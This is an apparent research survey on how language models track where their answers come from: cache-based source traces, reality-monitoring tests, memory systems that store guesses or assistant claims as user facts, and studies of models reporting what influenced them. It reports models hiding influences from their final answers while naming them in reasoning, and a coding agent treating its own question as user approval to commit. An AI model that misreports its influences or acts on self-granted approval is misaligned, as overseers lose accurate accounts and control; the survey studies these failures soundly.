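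None of this shows that the trace records which source the model used. The directions come from the difference between runs with "The capital of France is Paris" and runs with "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". In the first kind of run, the document contained the answer, but the model may not have taken it from there. The trace could therefore record that the document was relevant, that the answer came from it, or some mixture of the two. If it records only relevance, the model would report "context" even when it had answered "Paris" from its weights.

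The trace's position in the cache somewhat supports the relevance interpretation. When the researchers copied the question's vectors and the answer's vectors separately, the question's had more influence in most models, and the model computes most of them before it begins to answer. In their study of citations, Van Dort and Heuss found that the activation at "Uganda" in the question carried information about whether the document matched, which may be related. But the question's part of the cache also includes the last position of the prompt, where the model computes the first token of its answer. The trace could have formed there as the model chose between the document and its weights.

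The effect on answers also doesn't show that the signal encodes which source the model chose, because a signal that a relevant document is available could make the model more likely to copy from it. Shih and colleagues' authority direction also changed which source a model followed, even though it encoded how trustworthy a claim sounded rather than the model's choice of source.

Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the two meanings by keeping the document the same and changing the instructions. With the Tokyo document, one instruction told the model to use relevant documents and the other warned that the document might be wrong. They computed a new direction for the answer's values:

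d = mean over facts of {[V̄(Tokyo, use) − V̄(Tokyo, doubt)] − [V̄(Ottawa, use) − V̄(Ottawa, doubt)]}

"Use" and "doubt" stand for the two instructions. The second pair of terms removes the effect the instructions have when the document is irrelevant. Subtracting this direction at α = 3 changed the report on "Tokyo" answers from "context" to "knowledge" in 72.1% of cases for OLMo and 100% for Qwen. Adding it with the Ottawa document produced a "context" report much less often, in 37.7% of cases for OLMo and 2.5% for Qwen.

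The relevant document was present under both instructions, so a trace of its presence alone would not produce this result. But the instructions also changed the answer from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so the direction may partly encode which answer the model gave. The model may also have treated the document as less relevant after the warning. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that neither way of computing the direction isolates the model's use of the document.

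As with citations, masking retrieval heads would give a better comparison. The model would have to recall "Paris" from its weights while the Paris document was still in the context. The experimenter would then restore the heads and ask for the source. If the model still answered "context", the trace would seem to record that the document was available. If it switched to "knowledge", the trace must contain information about whether the document was used.

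### Which runs the experiment included

The 100% figure for copied caches applies only to eligible runs, in which the model had given the expected answer and the expected report before any edit. Because of this filter, if a run starts with "Paris" and "knowledge" and ends with "context", the edit must have changed the report. But the expected report depended on the type of document, and the researchers did not separately check where each "Paris" came from. With the true document, a run counted as correct if the model reported "context", even if the answer came from its weights.

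The filter excluded few runs in the main experiments, so it can't account for much of the effect there. It was stricter for the directions based on different instructions, where only 48.4% of the facts qualified for OLMo and 77.9% for Qwen.

The filter also removed any run in which a model copied "Tokyo" and then reported "knowledge". According to Johnson and Mitchell, people's correct and incorrect judgments about sources come from the same mechanisms. If that is true of these models, a misleading trace should explain at least some of their false reports. The researchers could test this by copying the cache from a run with a false report into another run and checking whether that run makes the same error.

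The conversations were also simple. Each had fewer than 300 tokens and included a one-sentence document. When the document was relevant, it used nearly the same words as the question. The source question had one wording and two possible answers, so a model that had used both the document and its weights could not report both. The researchers also turned off Qwen's written reasoning. A model that reasons in writing might note that it is using the document and could later base its report on that note.

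Afendulev and colleagues repeated the document changes and cache copies with Wikipedia paragraphs from DynamicQA, a set of questions on which a document and a model's memory can conflict. After they deleted or replaced a false paragraph, 98.4–100% of the "context" reports stayed the same. When they copied the question-and-answer cache, 97.2–100% of reports matched the donor's. The main results therefore don't depend on single-sentence documents, but they did not test the steering directions or the clamp on these paragraphs.

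### Whether reading a trace is an inference

Unless a trace specifies the source itself, a model has to infer the source from the trace rather than read it directly. According to the source-monitoring framework, people also infer sources from traces. For example, someone who remembers a voice from a radio broadcast still has to infer that it came from the radio.

Experiments have not yet shown signs of a label that marks where an answer came from. The fitted directions differ between layers and between the question and the answer, and the keys and values both contribute. The experiments don't rule out a label spread over many places, but a set of cues, such as a match between the document and the question, would produce the same results. If the model uses such cues, it would combine them when asked for its source, much as a person combines the features of a memory.

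A model can detect an internal signal without being able to tell what caused it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated another of Lindsey's experiments on large open models. They added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. The models could detect that something unusual had happened, but they often could not identify the concept and made up common, concrete ones instead. Similarly, a source trace could indicate that a document affected an answer without indicating how, and the model could fill in the rest of the explanation itself.

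An inferential report can still meet Comșa and Shanahan's criterion, as the temperature example shows. It could also meet Lindsey's requirement that the influence be internal, since copying the cache changed the report without changing the text. It remains uncertain whether the report describes the state that caused it. If the trace records only relevance, then "context" is an inference that the document was used, based on its relevance.

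A model could often infer the source of its answer correctly even if it kept no record of which source it had used. In Abbas and colleagues' substitution test, Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passages for about 92% of the claims. By that measure, a model that replied "context" whenever it had a relevant passage would be right about 92% of the time.

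## Keeping track of sources in stored conversations and notes

When a model gives "context" as its source, it may still be unclear whether the answer came from the user's words or the model's own. For example, if the model answers that a meeting is on Thursday, the user may want to know whether Thursday was first mentioned in one of their own messages or one of the model's.

Chat software labels the start of each turn with the speaker. While those labels are in the context, a model can tell who first said that a meeting is on Thursday, for example, by finding the first sentence that says so and checking which label precedes it. In a long conversation, the model may give too little attention to the right turn or find a similar sentence by the other speaker. If the application has replaced the early turns with a summary, the summary may include the day of the meeting but not who mentioned it.

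The labels can also be wrong. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, treating its own messages as instructions from the user. In a case another user shared, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as approval. Dwyer suspected that the harness, the software that runs the model, had labeled the model's internal messages as the user's. If so, the model correctly read a false label. Other users reported similar errors in other interfaces, apparently when conversations neared the limit of the context window, which would fit failed lookup better than false labels. These are anecdotes, and deciding between the two explanations would require the exact text the model received, including its labels.

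### Telling its own words from supplied ones

In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test of this ability to six open models: four versions of Gemma 3 with 12 or 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, and the larger Llama 4.

The test uses pairs of related words, drawn from lists of the kind that make people falsely remember hearing "sleep". In half of the trials the model receives both words, such as "bed" and "pillow", and has to repeat the second. In the other half the second word is blank and the model has to come up with one. It then has to say whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. The researchers arranged these steps in three ways:

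| Arrangement | Procedure | In the conversation when the model names the source |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | The model completes the pair, rates how related the words are, names the source and gives its confidence in a single reply | The current pair |
| Chain of turns | The same four steps take four turns | The current pair and the model's earlier replies |
| Delayed test | The model completes 10 or 20 pairs, then sees only the first word of each and names the source of the second | All the pairs and replies |

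In the first two arrangements, every model identified 100% of its own words. Accuracy on supplied words ranged from 47.9%, for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in the chain of turns, to 100%. All the errors were therefore supplied words that models labeled as their own. A model that always answered "internal" would also score 100% on its own words, so that score means little without the score on supplied words.

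Many of the errors began before the source question, when the model failed to repeat the supplied word. Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination. For example, a model given "bed" and "pillow" might write "blanket" and then report the second word as "internal". The test counts this as an error, although the model did come up with "blanket". Reading hallucinations were the strongest predictor of wrong source judgments on supplied words.

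Copying errors don't explain every failure, because the same Gemma model was also worse at identifying sources in the chain of turns. In the one-turn arrangement, it miscopied 63.2% of the supplied words but gave the right source for all 53 that it copied correctly. In the chain of turns, it miscopied only 10.4% but gave the right source for just 53.5% of the 129 that it copied correctly.

Ranjan and colleagues attribute the perfect scores on the models' own words to direct retrieval from the context, without inference about the source. That seems right, because the prompt shows either a word or a blank, and a model can answer by checking which one is there. Anyone who read the transcript could do the same, so these scores are not evidence that a model has special access to how it produced a word.

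### After a delay

For the delayed test, Ranjan and colleagues ran 200 conversations for each combination of model, number of pairs, and feedback condition. Without feedback, the models were correct on 76.3% of supplied words but only 38.5% of their own, which reversed the earlier advantage for their own words.

Much of this reversal comes from a preference for one answer, since the models also called 61.5% of their own words "external". Signal detection theory separates such a preference from the ability to tell two things apart. Its measure of ability is

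d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

where *H* is the share of its own words that a model calls "internal", *F* is the share of supplied words that it calls "internal", and z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. With the average rates, *H* is 0.385 and *F* is 0.237, which gives a d′ of about 0.4. A model that can't tell the two kinds of word apart has a d′ of 0. One with no preference for either answer needs to be right 84% of the time to reach 2.

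Most models had an average per-conversation d′ of about 0. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. One version of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model called all of its own words "external" in 376 of 400 conversations and all of them "internal" in the other 24. For most models, then, the higher score on supplied words reflects a preference for one answer more than an ability to identify where words came from.

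After each trial, feedback indicated whether the model's last response was right. With this feedback, average accuracy was 56.5% on supplied words and 56.7% on the models' own words. Balanced accuracy was 57.4% without feedback and 56.6% with it, so on average feedback removed the models' preference for answering "external" without making them better at telling the two kinds of words apart.

Feedback changed individual models in different directions. After 10 pairs, it raised the d′ of Llama 3.3 to 2.28 but lowered that of one 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to −0.95. A negative value means that the model tended to swap the two answers. It could still distinguish the words to some extent, since reversing its answers would have given better results than chance. Feedback also made the models miscopy more often, multiplying the odds of a reading hallucination by 3.7 in the shorter conversations.

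After a delay, the models' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. On the six-point scale, their confidence was 0.06 points higher for correct judgments than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with feedback. Confidence differed far more between models than between correct and wrong judgments.

After 10 pairs with feedback, Llama 3.3 identified sources better than it did without feedback, but its confidence separated correct judgments from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.34, which is worse than guessing. This figure combines judgments about supplied words with judgments about the model's own words. For supplied words alone, feedback strengthened the link between confidence and accuracy. The low figure therefore reflects different levels of confidence for the two kinds of word, and it doesn't show that confidence stopped tracking accuracy within each kind.

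### Inference or failed lookup

The delayed test resembles a test of human memory, but the earlier turns were in the same conversation, so a model could still have found the pair that began with "bed" and checked whether the second word was blank. The low scores may only show that models often failed to find the right pair. Asking for the second word itself would have separated failures to find the pair from failures to judge its source, but the test didn't do this.

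The software that ran the models may also have dropped early pairs from the longer conversations, leaving the model to guess, if its context limit was too short. Ranjan and colleagues used the default limit and did not state its size. Dropped pairs are less likely to explain the results after 10 pairs, which were also near chance for most models.

Ranjan and colleagues see the advantage for supplied words as consistent with the source-monitoring framework, in which people infer a memory's origin from its features. But a general preference for answering "external" would produce the same advantage. Errors that follow a misleading feature would be better evidence of inference. The models rated pairs they had completed themselves as more related than supplied pairs, by 12.8 points out of 100. A model that used relatedness as a cue would tend to call closely related pairs "internal", which would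 raise its accuracy on its own words and lower it on supplied ones. Their accuracy analysis estimated a single effect of relatedness for both kinds of word, so these opposite effects could have canceled out.

The delayed test therefore shows that the models' source judgments were poor, but not how they arrived at them. An experimenter could investigate this with Afendulev and colleagues' method, by replacing only the cached vectors for the blank with those for a supplied word. If the report switched to "external", the model would be checking the pair when asked; otherwise, the report would depend on state stored elsewhere.

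### How a guess becomes something the user said

When a model writes a note for later conversations, it still has the speaker labels, but it may leave them out of the note.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which ChatGPT stored a reasonable guess about a user as a fact. The user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." The user had not said so, and the request could have been for a friend's birthday party.

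Suppose the application inserts the note a month later, when the user asks for concert recommendations. The model suggests a tribute band and explains, "You told me you like Nirvana." If the user objects, the model can reread the note and find the same statement. It has read the note correctly but is wrong about where the claim came from. The original request is no longer in the context, so neither a better search of the context nor a trace in the current KV cache could show that the claim began as a guess.

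To see how often notes go beyond what users say, Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 notes from ChatGPT users who had donated their chat histories. In 96% of cases, they found no request from the user to save anything. They had GPT-4o compare each note with the user's messages and earlier notes:

| Support for the note | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
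| Weakly supported (including the Nirvana note) | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Some of the unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files, which were not in GPT-4o's input. But the comparison included earlier notes, so an old guess could count as support for a new note that repeated it. When the input included only the message that triggered the note, the average rating fell from 4.25 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Much of the support therefore came from elsewhere in the history, and the ratings don't measure how much of it was the user's own words.

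A note can also give a remark more importance than it had in the conversation. In an experiment in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five models wrote notes after a chat about an everyday task, such as planning a dinner menu, that included a passing remark. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms, compared with 0–5% after the same chat without the remark. The notes had less effect on later answers. Only one model, DeepSeek, clearly left out more of the important information when the chat had included the remark.

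Storing the assistant's words as the user's is the mistake most like the one in Ranjan and colleagues' test. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and mentions Linda and Joseph. The memory system then stores Mark as the friend.

Their benchmark contains many such false statements, which the assistant makes and the user never confirms. Chen and colleagues generated about 30,000 rounds of dialogue for 20 fictional users and ran them through several memory systems. They then measured how many facts each system stored correctly and how many of the assistant's false statements it ignored. Subtracting the second figure from 100% gives the share it stored:

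| Memory system | Reference facts stored | Assistant's false statements stored |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% |

The two columns use different scoring, so small gaps between them mean little. Still, four of the five systems stored the assistant's false statements about as often as facts, or more often. Memobase looks the most resistant to false statements, but mainly because it stored little of anything. When Chen and colleagues added long stretches of irrelevant dialogue, Mem0 stored 12.4% of the false statements, but only 3.2% of the facts.

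Once a false note is in the store, later steps rarely catch it. In *MemGuard*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined cases where a system answered a question even though the conversation didn't contain enough evidence. They traced each error to the earliest step that went wrong, and 97.7% began when the system wrote unsupported or overgeneralized notes. When the conversation did contain the answer, 63.8% of errors began when the system searched its notes.

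### Storing the origin with the note

One remedy is to record where each note came from. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory system that stores each note with the identifiers of the original messages and a label marking it as the user's belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. The Nirvana note could then point to the request that prompted it, and the note about Mark would be labeled as something the assistant said.

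The best time to record the speaker is while the conversation still has its labels, because software can copy the speaker from the message record without using a model. It is harder to tell whether a note restates the message or contains an inference from it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) argues that interfaces should keep what a system has seen about a user distinct from what it has concluded, and let users trace both back to the original messages. A correct speaker label alone wouldn't have fixed the Nirvana note, since the message did come from the user.

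Existing products differ in whether they keep a note's source. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that Mem0 loses a note's origin when it updates the note, Memobase deletes its sources, and Supermemory keeps the piece of text that a note came from. Keeping that text makes a false note possible to find later, but doesn't prevent it from being stored. In Chen and colleagues' test, Supermemory stored nearly half of the assistant's false statements.

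*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMIR, a system that stores exact passages from a conversation separately from the claims a model derives from them. A claim must point to at least one passage to be used, and a retrieved passage reaches the answering model only through a claim linked to it. The answering model has instructions to report insufficient evidence when the claims don't answer the question.

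On BEAM-100K, a benchmark of 400 questions about 20 long dialogues, MEMIR averaged 48.3, compared with 40.7 for the best of five other systems. On questions that a system should decline to answer, it scored 37.5 and the best alternative scored 25.0. On LoCoMo, another benchmark, MEMIR did better than the alternatives on most types of question but worse on those that combine several facts, where it scored 70.2 compared with 74.8 for an alternative that also used GPT-4.1-mini. Neither benchmark has a question type specifically about who said something, so these scores measure how good the answers are and only indirectly how well the systems track sources.

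A pointer to a passage can also be incomplete or misleading. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) proposes checking each new note twice, first against the messages it cites and then against a wider part of the history. If only the second check finds support, the note may be true but its citations are incomplete. Rejecting every note that fails the first check would discard some valid ones.

Even a complete record of a note's origin doesn't show that the note is still true. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of an authentic booking confirmation, which remains traceable after someone cancels the booking. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested a similar case with two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem. Early in a conversation, someone mentioned that Alice was an administrator, but she later stopped being one. Kwon then had an agent that used the stored notes decide on 16 access requests from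 her. The agent wrongly granted 69% of the requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem when the conversation didn't include the correction, and none when it did.

The model that reads a note also has to take the note's origin into account. Kwon gave five models the false statement that Alice was an administrator, worded in different ways. When it was stated plainly, each model wrongly approved 81% of her requests. Adding "a user states" made no difference for three models and almost none for a fourth, but it lowered the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 47%. Saying that Alice was "probably" an administrator lowered the rate to 40% or less for every model.

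Kwon concludes that models respond to how confident a note sounds rather than to its source, though Haiku is an exception. Both memory products removed the original hedging in every test of a planted remark, while a store that kept the exact words preserved it. The experiment measured models' decisions and did not ask them where claims came from, so a model that ignored "a user states" when approving a request might still have repeated those words if asked.

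## How accurately models say what influenced them

A model can misreport the source of its answer by omission, leaving out information that changed the answer, or by false attribution, naming information that made no difference. Zhou and colleagues measured both errors with their removal test, which counts information as influential if the model gives the answer that the information points to, but rarely gives that answer in four runs with the information removed.

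Each prompt told the model to end with a line beginning "RELIED ON:". The line had to name any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none" if the model had answered from its own knowledge. These three cases come from a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained to write such lines:

| Information in the prompt | Answer without it | Answer with it | Final line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
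| A user claims expertise and gives a wrong answer | A different answer | The user's answer | Names the user's claim | Correct report |
| A user suggests that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas* | Bobby Ewing, four times | J.R. Ewing | "none" | Omission |
| A user suggests that a Monopoly set has 32 houses | 32, four times | 32 | Names the suggestion | False attribution |

The score depends only on whether the model correctly reports its source. The model reported its source correctly for the expert's question, even though its answer was wrong, but misreported the source of its correct answer about Monopoly.

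### Eleven frontier models

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 1,708 questions. About half were trivia, and the rest invited common misconceptions. Each model answered every question once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one, both worded tentatively.

| Model | Named influential suggestions | Named non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
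|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

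Nine of the models named at most 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini named more, but they also named many that had made no difference. When a suggestion had changed an answer but the model named nothing in the final line, it disclosed the influence elsewhere in its response in at most 3% of cases.

Wrong suggestions influenced only 0.6–5.9% of answers to the trivia questions and 3.1–11.8% of answers to the others, depending on the model. Models that wrote "none" on the final line were therefore usually right, so the omissions are easy to overlook. Claude Opus 5.5 was influenced in 126 of over 3,400 responses, and it named the suggestion in about 13 of those 126.

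The instruction asked what the answer "depends on" without defining it, so a model might take a suggestion, decide that it sounds right and consider the answer its own. The researchers therefore gave three open models a stricter instruction, to name information only if their answer would have been different without it. This changed how often the models named suggestions more than how accurately they did so. Qwen3-14B, for example, named 78–97% of influential suggestions but also 44–46% of the others. The researchers didn't test the stricter instruction on the frontier models.

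How well a model reports its sources also depends on where the information appears. The researchers put an answer in the system prompt, the operator's instructions to the model, for eight of the frontier models. When they labeled it as an answer key for grading, Gemini 3.1 Pro named it in 92% of the cases where it influenced the response and in none of the others, a balanced accuracy of 0.96. When they presented the same kind of answer as neutral background, Gemini named it almost every time, whether or not it influenced the response. GPT-5 never named the answer key when it was influential, but there were only eight such cases.

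### Passages and tool outputs

The frontier tests did not include retrieved passages or tool outputs, which Zhou and colleagues tested only on open models. These are the results for Qwen3-8B before any extra training:

| Information | Named when influential | Named when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Another AI's answer | 16% | 4% | 0.56 |
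| Result of a web search (tool output) | 94% | 49% | 0.72 |
| Retrieved passage | 98% | 65% | 0.66 |

Nearly all of the model's errors about passages were false attributions, while nearly all of its errors about users' suggestions were omissions. Two other open models also made false attributions, naming search results as an influence in 57% and 34% of the cases where the results had made no difference.

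The passages came from FaithEval, a benchmark that pairs science questions with text arguing for a wrong answer. If a passage has a 50% chance of being influential, the model naming it raises that chance only to about 60%. This fits the finding by Abbas and colleagues that most of their models attached citations to nearly every answer, including those from memory. Such a model will usually answer yes when a user asks whether it used a document.

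### Training the final line

Zhou and colleagues developed a training method called CREDIT, which teaches a model to report the results of removal tests on its own answers:

1. The model answers training questions that come with a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool output or another AI's answer. It ends each response with a "RELIED ON" line.
2. The researchers use the removal test to label the information influential or not.
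3. They replace only the final line. If the information was influential, the new line names it and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise the new line is "RELIED ON: none". The reasoning and the answer stay as the model wrote them.
4. They fine-tune the model on the edited responses, about 27,500 of them for Qwen3-8B, with up to two non-influential examples for each influential one.

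No human has to label the data, and the labels describe this model's behavior. The same suggestion can influence one model and not another, depending on whether the model would answer correctly without it.

The table shows balanced accuracy on users' suggestions before and after training. The last two columns include only answers that agreed with the suggestion.

| Model | All, before | All, after | Agreeing, before | Agreeing, after |
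|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The share of influential suggestions that Qwen3-8B failed to mention fell from 100% to 14%, while the share of non-influential suggestions that it wrongly cited as influences rose from 1% to 14%. Training on the same final lines, but matched to the wrong examples, left balanced accuracy at 0.50, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format.

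Answers that match the suggestion are the better test. A simple rule that names the suggestion as an influence whenever it matches the answer would score 0.76–0.89 on all answers, because a model rarely gives a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced it. On the largest set of questions, the rule beat the trained DeepSeek model, 0.87 to 0.80. But users can already see whether an answer matches the suggestion, and among matching answers the rule scores exactly 0.50. The trained models scored 0.74–0.82 on matching answers, which shows that they had also learned something about whether an answer depended on the suggestion.

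Most of the remaining mistakes confuse information in the prompt with the model's own knowledge. The researchers examined 50 false attributions by the trained Qwen3-8B, and in 48 of them the model would have given the same answer without the information. In 32 of 50 omissions, it presented an answer it had taken from the prompt as its own knowledge. Both errors were more common when its knowledge was less reliable. When its answer agreed with the prompt, it falsely credited the prompt 16% of the time if it had given that answer in all four runs without the information, and 40% of the time if it had done so in only three.

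### Where the training doesn't carry over

The results for Qwen3-8B depend on which kinds of information the training covered:

| Information | Untrained | Trained on suggestions only | CREDIT (four kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata (never in training) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Claimed expertise (never in training) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
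| System-prompt note (never in training) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

A model trained only on users' suggestions learned to name either a suggestion or nothing, so it stopped naming tool outputs that had changed its answer. A model trained on all four kinds of influence also improved on some kinds it had never seen. On the FaithEval passages, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77–0.84 across three training runs, mainly because it named fewer passages that had not affected its answer.

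The clearest failure was in acknowledging the influence of system-prompt notes. When a neutral note contained a wrong answer, the trained model followed it so often that only 1% of its answers were right, but it named the note in only 2% of the cases where the note influenced its answer. Another instruction that explicitly mentioned system prompts helped only slightly. Zhou and colleagues did not include such notes in training, so it is unclear whether more examples would fix the problem.

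Rewording the unseen kinds of information also reduced the gains from training, to 0.04 for metadata and 0.08 for claimed expertise, because the untrained model did better on the new wording. The trained model scored 0.78 and 0.81, slightly higher than with the original wording.

The task was harder when a prompt contained two pieces of information that pointed to different answers. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on these prompts from 0.64 to 0.75. But when the influential piece was another AI's answer, the two trained Qwen models named it in only 8–9% of cases. This matters for retrieval because prompts there typically contain several passages, which may disagree.

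### Disclosure in the reasoning but not in the answer

Sometimes a model's written reasoning correctly reports an influence that its answer leaves out. Asked which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated, the trained Qwen3-8B followed a false metadata tag and answered "Fidel Castro" instead of Leon Trotsky. Its reasoning named the tag as the source, but its final line was "RELIED ON: none".

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured how often 12 open reasoning models fail to mention what influenced their answers. The method extends a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions with hints and checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints. According to Young, the disclosure rate was as low as 25% for some types of hint.

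Young paired 498 questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for related keywords. In the 10,506 responses that gave the hint's wrong answer, the keywords appeared as follows:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
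| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 answers. Disclosure also varied with the type of hint. Models that followed a professor's opinion mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time, while 62.7% of responses that followed improperly obtained information mentioned it only in the reasoning.

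These figures probably overstate the problem for source reports. The prompts did not ask for a source, unlike those of Zhou and colleagues. The reasoning is also much longer than the answer, so it has more chances to contain a word such as "source" or "pattern" for some other reason. Young also counted every answer that matched a hint's wrong option as influenced, although a model might have made some of those mistakes without the hint. Still, the 0% rate for GPT-OSS-120B would be hard to explain by keyword matching alone. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee more disclosure. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study, GPT-OSS-120B had the second-shortest reasoning and the second-highest rate of disclosing hints in it.

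Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, but this did not improve its final answer. They added a sentence to the reasoning of influential training examples, acknowledging that the user's suggestion was shaping the answer. After training, the model acknowledged influence in its reasoning with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, while the balanced accuracy of its final line stayed at 0.50.

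The training data was one possible explanation. The researchers had left the model's own final lines in the examples, and in 59% of the influential examples that line was "none", so the training might have taught the model to deny the influence. They repeated the training without using the final line. The reasoning scored 0.73 and the final line still scored 0.50, with the model naming none of the 52 influential suggestions. This is probably because the model learned when to write one particular sentence but nothing in the training linked that sentence to the final line, so the model kept writing "none" there.

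CREDIT has the opposite weakness. The model often drafts its final line in its reasoning, and CREDIT trains the final line without correcting those drafts. After training, the final line contradicted the draft in 26% of the responses that had one, up from 2%. Someone who monitors the reasoning could therefore get a different account of the same response than someone who reads only the answer.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They insert a word or a hint into a question and check whether the model's decision changes. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model asked why chooses "to be helpful". If adding the word "secretly" changes the choice to "to take credit", the explanation should mention that word. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion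 that changed the decision or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. A model can't do well by mentioning every insertion, because half of them have no effect.

A model's score is the correlation between whether an insertion influenced it (*I*) and whether it mentions that insertion (*M*). If a model mentions 80 of 100 influential insertions and 20 of 100 non-influential ones, the correlation is 0.6 and the balanced accuracy is 0.8. When the insertions were random words, reinforcement learning raised the correlation from near zero to 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B.

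Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether the inserted word had changed their decision. These models reached correlations of 0.537 and 0.552, but when asked to explain their decisions, they often wrote that the word had no effect. Predicting an influence and disclosing it seem to require separate training, at least in models of this size. Training on random words carried over only weakly to hints about what a user or teacher believes, with a correlation of 0.178 for Llama and no comparable effect for Qwen.

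In the reinforcement learning experiments, the labels came from the original model, but training can change a model's decisions as well as its explanations. Some of the improvement may therefore come from decisions that moved closer to the labels, and the researchers did not measure how much.

### Prediction or self-access

A trained model could accurately report what influenced its answer without using any information about its own processing. It might have learned that suggestions matter more for obscure questions than for easy ones, which an outsider could also learn. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term "privileged access" for the alternative, in which a model uses internal information that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behavior.

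Zhou and colleagues claim that their trained model attributes influence accurately, not that it introspects. Their own checks show that the model's final line was useful, but mostly for what an informed outsider could have worked out. Among answers that adopted a suggestion, a classifier that saw only the question and the suggestion predicted influence with an AUROC of 0.78, and adding the final line raised this to 0.87. A classifier that also knew whether the suggestion was correct reached 0.91 without the line, and adding the line raised this by only 0.03.

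Untrained models often seem to give a default reply rather than report what influenced them. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-8B almost never named a user's suggestion. But when Karvonen, Ong and colleagues asked the same model in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) whether its answer would change without a hint, it replied "yes" at least 99% of the time, whether or not the hint had mattered. The two studies used different prompts and only one allowed written reasoning, but a model with reliable access to what had influenced it should not switch from almost never reporting an influence to almost always reporting one.

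The standard test for privileged access trains two models on identical data about one of them. If both learn only from the data, they should predict equally well, whereas privileged access should give the model that is predicting itself an advantage. Results with almost the same pair of models conflict:

- Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. Qwen3-8B predicted the full result correctly in 83.4% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 58.1%.
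- Karvonen and colleagues used behaviors from ordinary conversations. One model misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Models trained to predict the effects of such edits did no better on themselves than on each other.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or a wider range of behaviors may require more training before the advantage appears. They also found that trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that had no training on the task and saw only the transcript.

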